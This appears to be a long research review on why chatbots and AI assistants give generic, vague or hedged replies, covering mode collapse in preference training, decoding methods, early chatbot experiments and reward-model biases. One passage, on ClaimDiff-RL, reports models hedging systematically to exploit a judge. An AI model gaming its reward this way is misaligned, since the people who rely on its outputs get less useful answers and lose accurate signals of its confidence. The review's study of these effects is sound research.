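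The formula also assumes that preference training starts from the base model, whereas it usually follows supervised fine-tuning. The bias would then still favour replies typical of the base model, but the result would not be a sharpened copy of a single distribution. More data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it, because it comes from the raters.

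### Sharpening and searching for the mode

As the exponent grows, the sharpened distribution approaches one that puts all the probability on the base model's most probable reply, at least among equally useful replies. This reply is the mode, which was the target of beam search in early chatbots, so typicality bias mathematically connects those chatbots to preference-trained assistants.

In the evening-plans example, squaring the probabilities, which is what happens when α equals β, raised "not much" from 10% of sampled replies to 55%. The same typicality bias can cause both vagueness and mode collapse on a specific reply, depending on whether the most probable reply is generic or something like a particular joke about coffee.

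Sampling avoids the effect of beam search but not the effect of sharpening. Preference training changes the probabilities themselves, so an assistant can repeat itself even when it samples.

The other difference matters more for the proposed common cause. The formula for preference training includes usefulness, *u*, which a search for the most probable reply ignores. Suppose α and β are both 0.1 and raters consider "not much" half a point less useful than a specific answer. The usefulness term then divides the odds of "not much" by about 150, reducing its share of replies from 55% to less than 1%. Typicality bias can make an assistant generic when raters see little difference in usefulness between the replies, but a clear preference for informative answers would easily outweigh it.

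The theory also predicts that, among equally good answers, a collapsed model will choose the one that was most probable before preference training. The probability that counts is the one given the prompt, so the theory can allow "serendipity" as the answer to "pick a word" even though the word is rare in general. If base models given that prompt clearly favoured some other word, that would contradict the theory.

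### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues used their account to design verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. They reasoned that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes, it is a list of different jokes. They therefore ask the model for several replies, with the probability of each, and choose among them.

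In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made the replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, measured by how much they differed in meaning. The average diversity score for jokes rose from 30.0 to 62.5 out of 100, but asking for a list of jokes without probabilities already raised it to 58.8. The probabilities added more for poems, which scored 11.4 for direct requests, 18.3 for lists and 21.9 for verbalized sampling. Human judges also rated the replies from verbalized sampling as the most varied on all three tasks, although for jokes the difference from a plain list was small.

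Later work found even less benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers when the plain request allowed up to 100, and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities.

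Both sets of results show that a model can repeat one answer while still being able to produce many others, but they explain little about why it repeats itself. Any process that concentrated the probabilities for single answers, whether or not raters preferred familiar text, would leave variety that a request for a list could bring out.

### What the KL penalty aims for

Both the Borda and the typicality accounts attribute the problem to the ratings. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined the training objective instead. They concluded that, under common settings, perfectly successful training would concentrate a model's output on very few answers.

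Their analysis uses the same ideal solution as before, written as a comparison of two replies. The log of the ratio of their final probabilities equals the log of the ratio of their starting probabilities, plus the difference in reward divided by β. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, if two replies start out equally probable, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward reply about 10^43 times as probable. Training a reward model on noisy judgements almost inevitably produces differences of that size between equally good replies, so the target would be a single reply even if raters did not prefer familiar ones.

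*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that every reply with a starting probability above zero keeps a probability above zero, but a reply with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice. The two papers agree on the mathematics but define collapse differently, and GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is the relevant one for someone who keeps getting the same joke.

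If two replies have exactly equal rewards, the second term disappears and they keep their starting ratio, whatever the value of β. The three coffee jokes would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, and a starting split of 98%, 1% and 1% would not change either. The claim that the objective is "designed to mode collapse" therefore needs a qualification, because with equal rewards the target is concentrated only if the starting model already was. Preference training would then preserve a problem that arose earlier, perhaps in supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety and can increase or decrease it, depending on the model and the data.

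GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either "1" or "2". Either answer earned one point if the model formatted it correctly, and anything else earned nothing. They repeated the training several times with different penalty weights. In all but one of the runs with ordinary training, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most of those runs the number was "1", which was more probable at the start.

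No person rated these answers, so neither disagreement among raters nor their taste for the familiar can explain the result. The result also suggests that the stages of post-training that reward approval are not the only source of pressure toward generic replies. A program that marks answers right or wrong doesn't reward variety, so training on its marks can lead to mode collapse.

However, the target doesn't fully explain the experiment. If "1" was only somewhat more probable at the start, perfect training would have kept some of the "2"s. And if "most" runs settled on "1", at least one presumably settled on "2", which the target could never have favoured. Something in the training process must have pushed the model further than its objective required.

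### Why training may overshoot its target

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains that with right-or-wrong rewards, every distribution that produces only correct answers gets the same perfect score, whether it contains one answer or thousands. A KL penalty breaks the tie. As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the ideal solution becomes the base model with the wrong answers filtered out and the proportions among the correct ones unchanged, so it keeps all their variety.

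Dymetman argues that variety is lost because a real network usually can't represent this filtered distribution exactly and can only approximate it. When β is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. In his example, one candidate is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the correct proportions among three valid answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. His figures imply that training favors the second when β is below about 0.064. He demonstrates the mechanism with small constructed examples, so how much it contributes to collapse in large models is still unknown.

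Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give a different explanation. A model learns from the replies it produces, so training reinforces good replies more often if they are already common. Suppose a model gives one good answer 30% of the time, another equally good answer 20% of the time, and a bad answer the rest of the time. Good answers earn one point and the bad one earns nothing, so the average reward is 0.5 and each good answer scores 0.5 above it. In Sinha and colleagues' equations, the push each answer receives is its probability multiplied by this advantage. That gives 0.15 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so the first answer's lead grows even though the two are equally good.

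Sinha and colleagues' claim that this makes collapse inevitable is too strong for preference training as developers usually practise it. Their proof concerns a simplified model that maximizes reward alone, and they acknowledge that a KL penalty counteracts the drift. The drift also slows as the bad answers disappear, because the good answers then have less advantage over the average. Still, their account could explain why an early lead, even an accidental one, might decide which number a run settles on.

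These explanations suggest changing the training objective. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes penalizing only changes in the proportions among rewarded answers, so the model can abandon wrong answers freely. On mathematics problems, this outperformed an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards so that all replies above a chosen quality threshold are equally likely in the ideal solution. In the number task, many runs with this change learned to give "1" and "2" about equally often. The results were less clear when they trained a model on ordinary chat requests and tested it on creative questions. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.9 with a standard method to between 4.1 and 4.6, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. A measure of how much the answers differed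 in meaning barely changed.

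## Experiments on why early chatbots said "I don't know"

Developers no longer build general chatbots by training a small network on film subtitles and returning its most probable line. The systems of 2015 to 2020 are still useful as evidence because researchers could change one part, keep the rest, and see whether the replies became less generic. Researchers considered four possible causes. The training conversations may have contained too many stock replies, or too many different replies to the same prompt. Likelihood training may have been the wrong objective. Searching for the most probable reply may have produced dull replies from a reasonable model. Or the models may have been badly trained. The experiments point mostly to the search and to weak training. Likelihood training explains less than the researchers who first studied the problem thought.

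### A different score for choosing the reply

The chatbot that Li and colleagues tested also favored "I don't know" on questions other than "How old are you?" When they asked its name, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.91, against −1.55 for "My name is Robert". When they asked what it was doing, the figures were −0.86 for "I don't know" and −1.09 for "I'm going home". The phrase appeared in 0.45% of the training sentences, so a chatbot that matched its training data would use it about once in 220 replies. In their subtitle tests, however, four stock lines, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the chatbot's output.

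Li and colleagues blamed the score that picked the reply, log *p*(*T*|*S*), which measures how probable the reply *T* is after the prompt *S*. They replaced it with

log *p*(*T*|*S*) − λ log *p*(*T*),

where *p*(*T*) is the reply's probability when the prompt is unknown, and λ sets how heavily that counts against it.

Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% after "How old are you?" and "Twenty-five" a probability of 2%. Averaged over all prompts, the probabilities are 1% for "I don't know" and 0.01% for "Twenty-five". With λ at 0, the new score is the same as the old one, so "I don't know" scores higher. Once λ passes about 0.2, "Twenty-five" scores higher, because the prompt makes it 200 times as probable as usual and makes "I don't know" only five times as probable. With λ at 1, the score is the mutual information between the prompt and the reply. Mutual information is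 symmetric, so the score also measures how much the reply would help someone guess the prompt.

They trained the network in the usual way and used the new score only at decoding, to choose a reply, because training on the score directly was difficult and each new value of λ would have required another long training run. The same trained network therefore produced both the old replies and the new ones.

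Subtracting log *p*(*T*) penalizes ordinary fluent English as well as stock replies, and some of the output was ungrammatical. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine how a reply continues. In a second version, they reranked the candidates from beam search using another network trained to predict the prompt from the reply.

| Data | How the system chose its reply | Overlap with human replies (BLEU) | Distinct word pairs, as a share of all words |
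|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Most probable | 1.28 | 1.4% |
| Subtitles | Penalty for common replies | 1.74 | 6.6% |
| Subtitles | Reranking | 1.44 | 3.0% |
| Twitter | Most probable | 4.31 | 10.7% |
| Twitter | Penalty for common replies | 4.86 | 17.5% |
| Twitter | Reranking | 5.22 | 27.0% |

Both versions made the replies more varied and brought their wording closer to what people had written, so the old score was at least part of the cause, though how large a part is less clear. The new scores also included a term for length, and Li and colleagues tuned its weight together with λ, so some of the extra variety may come from longer replies. Reranking helped less on the subtitles because it can only choose among the candidates the model proposes, and those were mostly dull.

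For each of 1,000 Twitter messages, five judges compared a pair of replies. They preferred the reranked replies by a small margin. Their instructions told them to prefer specific replies to generic ones, so the result is better evidence of how specific the replies were than of how much people would enjoy them. Some of the new replies were specific but made little sense. Given the line "I'm losing my grip", the original subtitle system answered "I don't know what you are talking about", but with the penalty for common replies it answered "I'm the only one in the world".

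On other data, reranking made generic replies more common. For *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2018) trained a chatbot on seven million exchanges from Chinese social media and had it answer 100,000 prompts. It produced "I don't know, either" 3,296 times with the ordinary score and 4,404 times with reranking. "I want to know, too" rose from 3,211 replies to 13,764, about one in seven. Annotators rated 10.6% of the ordinary replies both relevant and interesting, but only 4.4% of the reranked ones.

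One possible reason is that "I want to know, too" does carry some information about the prompt, because it shows that somebody asked a question. The reranked system also answered an advertisement for tea with "I want to drink, too" and a question about miners' days off with "I want to have a holiday, too". A reader could guess the prompt's topic from these replies but nothing else. Another possible reason is that the reranker had too few candidates. Liu and colleagues' standard search kept five partial replies at a time, while Li and colleagues' kept 200.

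### Many possible replies to one prompt

By 2017, researchers were using the same network design for translation and conversation, yet only the chatbots gave short, empty output. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, suspected that the difference came from the data. An English sentence has a fairly definite meaning to translate into German, while a question like "What are you going to do?" has many equally good answers.

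To test this, they made a translation dataset more like conversation by shuffling the German sentences in some of its 5.8 million English–German pairs, so that those English sentences were paired with random German ones. They then trained the same network on each version of the dataset.

| Training data | Length compared with human text | Rarity of the words used | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 81.3% | 8.08 | 1.84 |
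| Translation, not shuffled | 98.9% | 11.1 | 27.2 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 97.9% | 10.9 | 24.4 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6% | 10.8 | 21.1 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6% | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| Translation, all shuffled | 74.0% | 9.34 | 0.02 |

(Rarity is the average negative log-probability of the words in the training data, so a higher number means rarer words. Human translations score 11.4 and the human film dialogue 8.79.)

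Every step of shuffling made the translations shorter and their words more common, as Wei and colleagues predicted, but the effect was small until all the pairs were random. With 75% shuffled, translations were still 92.6% as long as the human ones. An ideal model of those data would give the correct translation a probability of about 25%, far more than any other single sentence, so a search would still find it. With everything shuffled, the English sentence contains no information about the German one, so the last row shows what happens when a model cannot use its prompt at all. In real conversation, the prompt narrows down the replies but still leaves many good ones, and the experiment did not test that case.

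Dataset size also weakens the comparison between film dialogue and translation. The dialogue dataset had 221,000 examples, about one twenty-sixth as many as the translation data, so some of the chatbot's dullness may come from too little training data.

Liu and colleagues tried the opposite change, keeping only one randomly chosen reply for each prompt. Annotators scored relevance from 0 to 3, giving a 3 only to replies that were also interesting. The average score was 1.31 before the change and 1.30 after. The change would not have removed the problem completely, since two wordings of the same question could keep different replies. Still, if multiple replies to one prompt were the main cause, the score should have improved somewhat.

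### Removing stock replies from the data

In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019) removed the exchanges they thought were causing generic replies. They measured the entropy of each utterance, meaning how widely the utterances paired with it vary. A reply that appears three times after three different prompts has an entropy of 1.58 bits, while one that always follows the same prompt has an entropy of zero. They removed utterances with an entropy above 1 bit from their main dataset, DailyDialog, which contains 90,000 utterances of everyday conversation.

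One experiment filtered the chatbots' training data in two ways. The first removed open-ended prompts such as "What did you do today?", which have many different replies, and the second removed replies such as "I don't know", which follow many different prompts. Removing the replies worked better, although the researchers had expected open-ended prompts to be the bigger problem. This filter removed 7% of the exchanges, and the average reply grew from 8.6 words to 10.9 while the mix of words moved closer to that of human replies. Removing the prompts made the replies slightly longer but their words more common, and the mix of words moved further from that of human replies. These results are evidence against Wei and colleagues' explanation that the main problem is prompts with many good replies, and fit better with the idea that models overuse replies that suit many prompts.

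The gains were modest, and training for longer had a bigger effect. Csaky and colleagues first evaluated each model at the usual stopping point, where it predicted unseen conversations best. At that point, 14.9% of the word pairs in the unfiltered model's replies were distinct, and filtering out replies barely changed this (15.0%). After 150 passes through the data, the unfiltered model reached 29.7%, compared with 36.2% for people, and its replies had grown from 8.6 words to 11.5.

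By then the model had overfitted, meaning it was memorizing its training data and had become worse at predicting new conversations. Csaky and colleagues note that many test prompts also appeared in the training data, so the model may have been reciting memorized replies. Some of its replies were too specific to fit the prompt. The researchers used 17 automatic measures but no human judges, so they couldn't tell whether people would have preferred the overfitted model.

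Filtering helped less on the noisier datasets. On film dialogue, the best version raised the share of distinct word pairs from 0.1% to 0.8%, compared with 31% in human replies, and on Twitter the share fell.

Liu and colleagues kept all the exchanges but gave less weight in training to replies that appeared often in the dataset or whose length was far from the average. This cut "I don't know, either" from 3,296 replies to 847 and raised the average relevance score from 1.31 to 1.59. Weighting by length alone raised the score to 1.47, while weighting by frequency alone left it almost unchanged at 1.30. Only about 0.5% of the training replies occurred more than three times word for word, so the frequency rule affected few replies, and it may have missed stock replies with small differences in wording. Still, the result gives little support to the simplest version of the data explanation, that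 chatbots repeat a phrase because it is so common in the data.

### Comparing "I don't know" with the right answer

Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, did not use search. For each prompt from DailyDialog, they checked whether the model gave a higher score per word to "I don't know" or to the reply in the dataset. They did this for prompts from the training data, where the model had already seen the right reply many times, and for new prompts.

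They tested models with standard settings and models with the best settings from a wide search. The search varied the learning rate, vocabulary size, dropout, and label smoothing, among other settings. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization, and label smoothing trains the network to leave some probability for words other than the recorded one. The table shows the share of prompts for which "I don't know" scored higher than the actual reply.

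| Model | Training prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 71.5% | 87.8% |
| Tuned | 4.7% | 64.3% |
| Standard settings, filtered data | 62.1% | 84.5% |
| Tuned, filtered data | 10.8% | 69.3% |

Filtering with Csaky and colleagues' method lowered the first figure from 71.5% to 62.1%, while tuning lowered it to 4.7%.

These results are difficult to explain if the likelihood objective caused the preference for "I don't know", because a model that did better on the objective should then have preferred the phrase more often. The standard model ranked "I don't know" above most of the recorded replies, so it was doing badly on the objective it was trained with. The tuned model learned from the same conversations and did much better on the objective, but it rarely preferred the phrase.

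One complication is that label smoothing slightly changes the training objective. Jiang and de Rijke had suggested it as a remedy for over-confident chatbots, and Khayrallah and Sedoc did find it helpful. But the improvement can't be credited to label smoothing alone, because the tuned model also had less dropout, with the main setting cut from 0.4 to zero, which would make it easier to memorize the training replies.

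Memorization also explains why the figures for new prompts are much higher. Even a perfect model would often score "I don't know" above the reply a particular person gave, just as "not much" would score above nine in ten of the actual replies in the evening-plans example. The 64.3% therefore doesn't prove that the model was badly trained, but it does mean that a search for the most probable reply could return "I don't know" to most new prompts.

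Tuning had little visible effect on the conversation. In direct comparisons, judges preferred the tuned model 36.5% of the time and the standard one 36.3%; the rest were ties. On a five-point scale, ratings for interestingness rose from 2.6 to 2.7, while human replies scored 4.0.

### Sampling instead of searching

If the search method was causing the generic replies, drawing replies at random should have helped. Li and colleagues considered this in 2015 but argued that researchers should find a proper objective instead of adding noise to an inadequate one. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues later showed how much the decoding method could matter. They had GPT-2 Large, a model trained on web pages, continue the openings of 5,000 documents for up to 200 tokens each.

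| Method | Continuations ending in a repetitive loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.7% | 1.5 |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 28.9% | 1.5 |
| Sampling from all words | 0.2% | 22.7 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4% | 13.1 |
| Human text | 0.3% | 12.4 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so a low number means very predictable text. The model assigned its own loops far higher probability than human-written text. The search was therefore correctly finding probable text, and a more thorough search would not have fixed the problem. With a beam of 64 or more, the model ended its reply immediately, without writing anything.

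Sampling from all words stopped the loops but often produced nonsense. Each unlikely word has a tiny probability, but there are tens of thousands of them, so the model picked one fairly often and then had to continue from it. One passage about whales included the invented word "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. It did best on a score that combined human ratings with a statistical measure of variety.

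They suggested that human text is rarely the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious, as Grice had observed. They concluded that larger models trained in the same way would probably not solve the problem.

It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. GPT-2 was writing long passages, and its main fault was repeating itself, which is harder to do in a five-word reply. The evidence from conversation is mixed. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* found that greedy decoding gave more varied Twitter replies than beam search with a beam of 200 (14.8% distinct word pairs against 10.7%), as expected if a more thorough search makes replies duller. But *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) tested several search methods on one trained chatbot, with ratings from 41 people over 201 conversations, and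 found that beam search scored well above greedy decoding on every measure.

Beam size may account for part of this disagreement. Li and colleagues used a very large beam, and *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) describes a known pattern in which small beams give good text and larger ones give worse text. Many researchers attribute this pattern to a bias towards short sentences. The two experiments also measured different things, and an unoriginal reply can still make for a better conversation than a varied but clumsy one.

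### Meena and the two-part rating

In 2020, Google presented Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that read up to seven turns of a conversation before replying. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) explains that Meena was still trained to predict the next word, using 341 gigabytes of public social media conversations.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), a paper from Google, used a rating meant to give dull chatbots low scores. Raters first decided whether a reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. After "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would suit dozens of other remarks, while "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" passes both tests. "I don't know" passes only the first. When the researchers tested a dummy system that gave only generic answers,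 raters found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific.

The final score is the average of the two percentages, so the dummy system would get 35%. People scored 86%. Meena scored 72% in its basic form and 79% with tuned decoding and a filter on its output.

The researchers also compared eight versions of Meena that differed in size, design and length of training. The better a version predicted the next word, the higher it scored, and prediction accounted for 93% of the variation in scores. Specificity alone also rose with better prediction. This is the best evidence that weak models were a large part of the original problem. It also goes against the expectation that better models trained on the same objective would stay bland, although Holtzman and colleagues were mainly concerned with searching for the most probable text, whereas Meena sampled its replies.

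Meena was a larger and stronger model than the chatbots of 2015, and it also had cleaner data and a different way of choosing replies. Google's researchers had removed any message that appeared more than 100 times in the data, which would have taken out many stock replies. We can't tell from Meena's score alone which of these differences mattered most. But Meena still used likelihood training, which was evidently compatible with specific replies.

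Since then, pretraining on large amounts of general text has become standard. Galetzka and colleagues describe a competition to build the best chatbot on one shared dataset, which gave early evidence that pretraining helps. The winning team adapted GPT, a pretrained model, and reached a perplexity of 16.3 on unseen conversations, compared with 29.0 for the older recurrent networks. Modern assistants start from far stronger base models and usually sample their replies, so the conditions that produced "I don't know" in 2015 have largely gone. If assistants are still generic, the main reason is probably a later stage of their training.

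### How much each cause explains

The search is the cause of generic replies with the most direct evidence, because researchers made a system's output more varied by changing how it chose its text, without retraining the network. But searching for the most probable reply is a problem only when that reply is generic, which depends on the model and its data.

The frequency of "I don't know" in the training data poorly explains how often chatbots said it. The phrase was rare in the data, so something must have amplified it for it to dominate a system's output. Chatbots did need examples of the phrase to learn it, and removing replies that follow many prompts made some systems less dull, but cleaning the data never brought the replies close to human variety.

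Weak training explains why a model would rank "I don't know" above a reply it had seen repeatedly in training, which the data and the search can't explain. It also fits the results for fully shuffled translations, where a network that learned nothing useful from its input produced short sentences made of common words. But it doesn't fully explain the results on new prompts, where even the tuned model usually scored "I don't know" above the actual reply.

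Whether the objective is to blame for "I don't know" depends on which objective is meant. Li and colleagues meant the score used to pick a reply, and their results support blaming it. Vinyals and Le meant the score used to train the network, but results from Meena and the tuned DailyDialog model suggest that improving on that score makes a chatbot less inclined to say "I don't know". The first part of the proposed common cause therefore holds only when likelihood training is combined with a search for the single most probable reply, and it holds most clearly when the model is weak. The score that gave no credit for information was mainly the one developers applied after training to select that reply.

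## What raters and reward models prefer

Preference training can teach an assistant to hedge only if raters' choices, or the reward model's predictions of those choices, favor hedging. Raters slightly dislike expressions of uncertainty such as "I think", and most reward models penalize them heavily. Vague replies that sound confident do better, and reward models often prefer them even when people don't.

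### Narrow wrong answers and wide right ones

Psychologists studied how people weigh precision against accuracy long before AI assistants were trained on human preferences. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates of uncertain quantities and found that the rankings fitted a model that adds credit for accuracy to credit for informativeness. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe one of the questions, how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", and were told that the correct answer was 159. Although only the wide range contained the answer, 90% of participants preferred the narrow one.

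A rater who cared only about truth would have chosen the wide range. The result therefore supports Dorst and Mandelkern's view that people accept some risk of error for a more precise answer, and it counts against the idea that people prefer replies they cannot fault. This evidence is limited, though, because the narrow range missed by only nine countries and the wide one was almost useless. Yaniv and Foster also expected people to judge an error against the precision claimed. By their measure, "130–132" is a much worse estimate than "120–140", although their midpoints are about equally far from the truth.

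The UN participants knew the right answer, but someone rating an assistant's reply often doesn't. Yaniv and Foster point out that people reward an informative estimate as soon as they hear it, but reward accuracy later, once the facts are known. A rater can see immediately that "1847" is an exact year but has to look it up to learn that it is wrong, so raters in a hurry may reward invented detail. But *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) argues that wide ranges can look like better forecasts in retrospect. If so, asking raters to check facts more carefully could encourage vaguer answers.

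People also favor precision when they answer questions themselves. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges they were 95% sure of, the ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, a typical participant would have needed ranges about 17 times as wide. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even when they could be less precise. A "don't know" option let them avoid choosing between an answer they didn't trust and one too broad to be useful. These findings suggest that people would rather abstain than give a uselessly broad answer, so raters with the same preference should not push an assistant toward vagueness.

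### Reward models and vague replies

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* whether reward models also prefer specific answers. They defined a vague reply as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a vague reply about the health benefits of exercise says that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being, while a specific reply explains that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

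Vague and specific replies in existing data also differ in length, format and quality, so the researchers made their own pairs. GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote its answer as a general overview that mentioned many aspects without explaining any of them. It then rewrote the overview to be more concrete, going deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original answer, because rewriting can change a text in ways unrelated to vagueness.

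The study measured skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the vague version higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the version it scores higher is not the one most human labelers chose. If a reward model scores the vague version higher in six pairs out of ten and most labelers choose it in three, the skew is 60%, but the miscalibration could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how many of those pairs overlap.

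Averaged over four reward models, the skew for vagueness was about 61%, and miscalibration, the rate of disagreement with human labelers, was above 50%. On these pairs, the reward models therefore predicted human preference no better than chance. Three general-purpose models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed most with the human majority on vagueness and length.

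Bharadwaj and colleagues ran similar tests on length, list formatting, jargon and flattery. They then measured how strongly each of the five features correlated with a reply being preferred. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people slightly disliked these features while the reward model moderately favored them. The results varied by feature: reward models strongly favored lists, for instance, but people's preferences largely matched.

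The vagueness result comes from only 100 questions, all about research on language processing or closely related topics. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, which is too wide to conclude that the reward models did worse than chance. All four reward models also learned from the same preference data, so their results do not amount to four independent tests.

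The human judgments in the comparison have weaknesses too. Because the questions required expertise, the researchers labeled the vagueness pairs themselves, knowing what they were testing. Experts may also notice missing substance that ordinary raters would overlook. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Position* that people often produce ratings without holding a stable preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. However, harm is more contested than vagueness, and the three labelers agreed with each other more on vagueness than the raters did on any of the other four features.

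Formatting may explain some of the gap. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague reply is divided into labeled items such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", while the specific one is ordinary prose. In their separate test of formatting, models chose the more structured reply in 89.5% of pairs. A vague overview lends itself to a list because it covers many topics.

### Whether vague claims are harder to fault

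Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters may have penalized them less in the training data. This closely matches the second part of the proposed common cause, that preference training favors replies few raters would fault. Their experiment didn't test their suggestion, because it didn't vary whether the specific claims were true. One could test it directly by adding an error to some of the specific replies and checking whether the vague ones then won more often.

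The training data gives the suggestion little support. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, vagueness correlated with people's choices about as it did in the rewritten pairs, where the labelers leaned toward the specific versions. So the raters who produced the training data don't seem to have rewarded vagueness. Zhang and colleagues found a preference for familiar wording in other rating data, and such a preference could still help vague replies if they use more predictable language.

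An experiment on a different task shows that vagueness can hide errors. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. The AI's messages often just repeated the instruction. One group read these generic messages and could not see the board. A second group also got a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. A third group got the description and, on about half of the wrong moves, an expression of doubt. The researchers chose those moves using their knowledge of the right answers.

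| | Generic message | With precise description | With description and doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | 85.5 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| Wrong moves accepted | 78% | 57% | 36% |
| Correct moves accepted | 79% | 79% | 74% |

The generic messages sounded just as confident as the precise ones, but they gave people no way to notice a mistake. Adding a description exposed some errors without making people reject correct moves more often. An AI whose score depended on people accepting its moves would therefore do best with the generic message. But participants never chose between two messages, so the experiment explains how vagueness could earn approval without showing that raters prefer it.

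In the same study, expressions of doubt helped less when they were based on the AI's own uncertainty, which predicted its mistakes poorly. In that case, people accepted 50% of wrong moves but only 60% of correct ones. Raters who have seen an AI express doubt at the wrong moments would have good reason to dislike it.

Some developers already guard against hedging when they score individual claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images, using a reward based on comparing the claims in its captions. It penalizes systematic hedging that exploits the judge. Longer captions can contain more uncertain phrases without penalty, but each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it to about 61% of its original value. The penalty suggests that checking each claim encourages models to hedge, even if ordinary preference ratings don't.

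### Reward models penalize doubt

Uncertainty markers are easier to test than vagueness because a researcher can add "I think" without changing the claim. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had an open reward model score replies to questions about capital cities that used common expressions of certainty or doubt. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and doubtful ones scored −1.86.

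The reward model scores plain replies 5.89 points higher than doubtful ones. Under the usual formula for reward models, raters would choose the plain reply about 360 times as often. The raters behind the model's training data had a much weaker preference. Zhou and colleagues found doubtful language in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose doubtful replies 9% less often than plain ones. They also slightly preferred plain replies to emphatic ones.

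Even this mild dislike may be partly reasonable. Writers express more doubt when they are more likely to be wrong, so the doubtful replies may have contained more mistakes. The training data does not show whether the dislike is of the doubt or of the errors.

More recent reward models show the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions with known answers, comparing "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last, so preferring the plain version of a right answer is not a fault. The more revealing tests use wrong answers, where doubt is appropriate, or compare a hedged right answer with a plain wrong one.

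| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer expresses doubt (points) | Prefers doubt on a wrong answer, math | Prefers doubt on a wrong answer, PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 26.7% | 31.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3.3% | 23.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 5.6% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.7% | 8.3% |

(Accuracy is how often the model scores the right answer above a wrong one, averaged over four sets of questions. PlausibleQA is a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers.)

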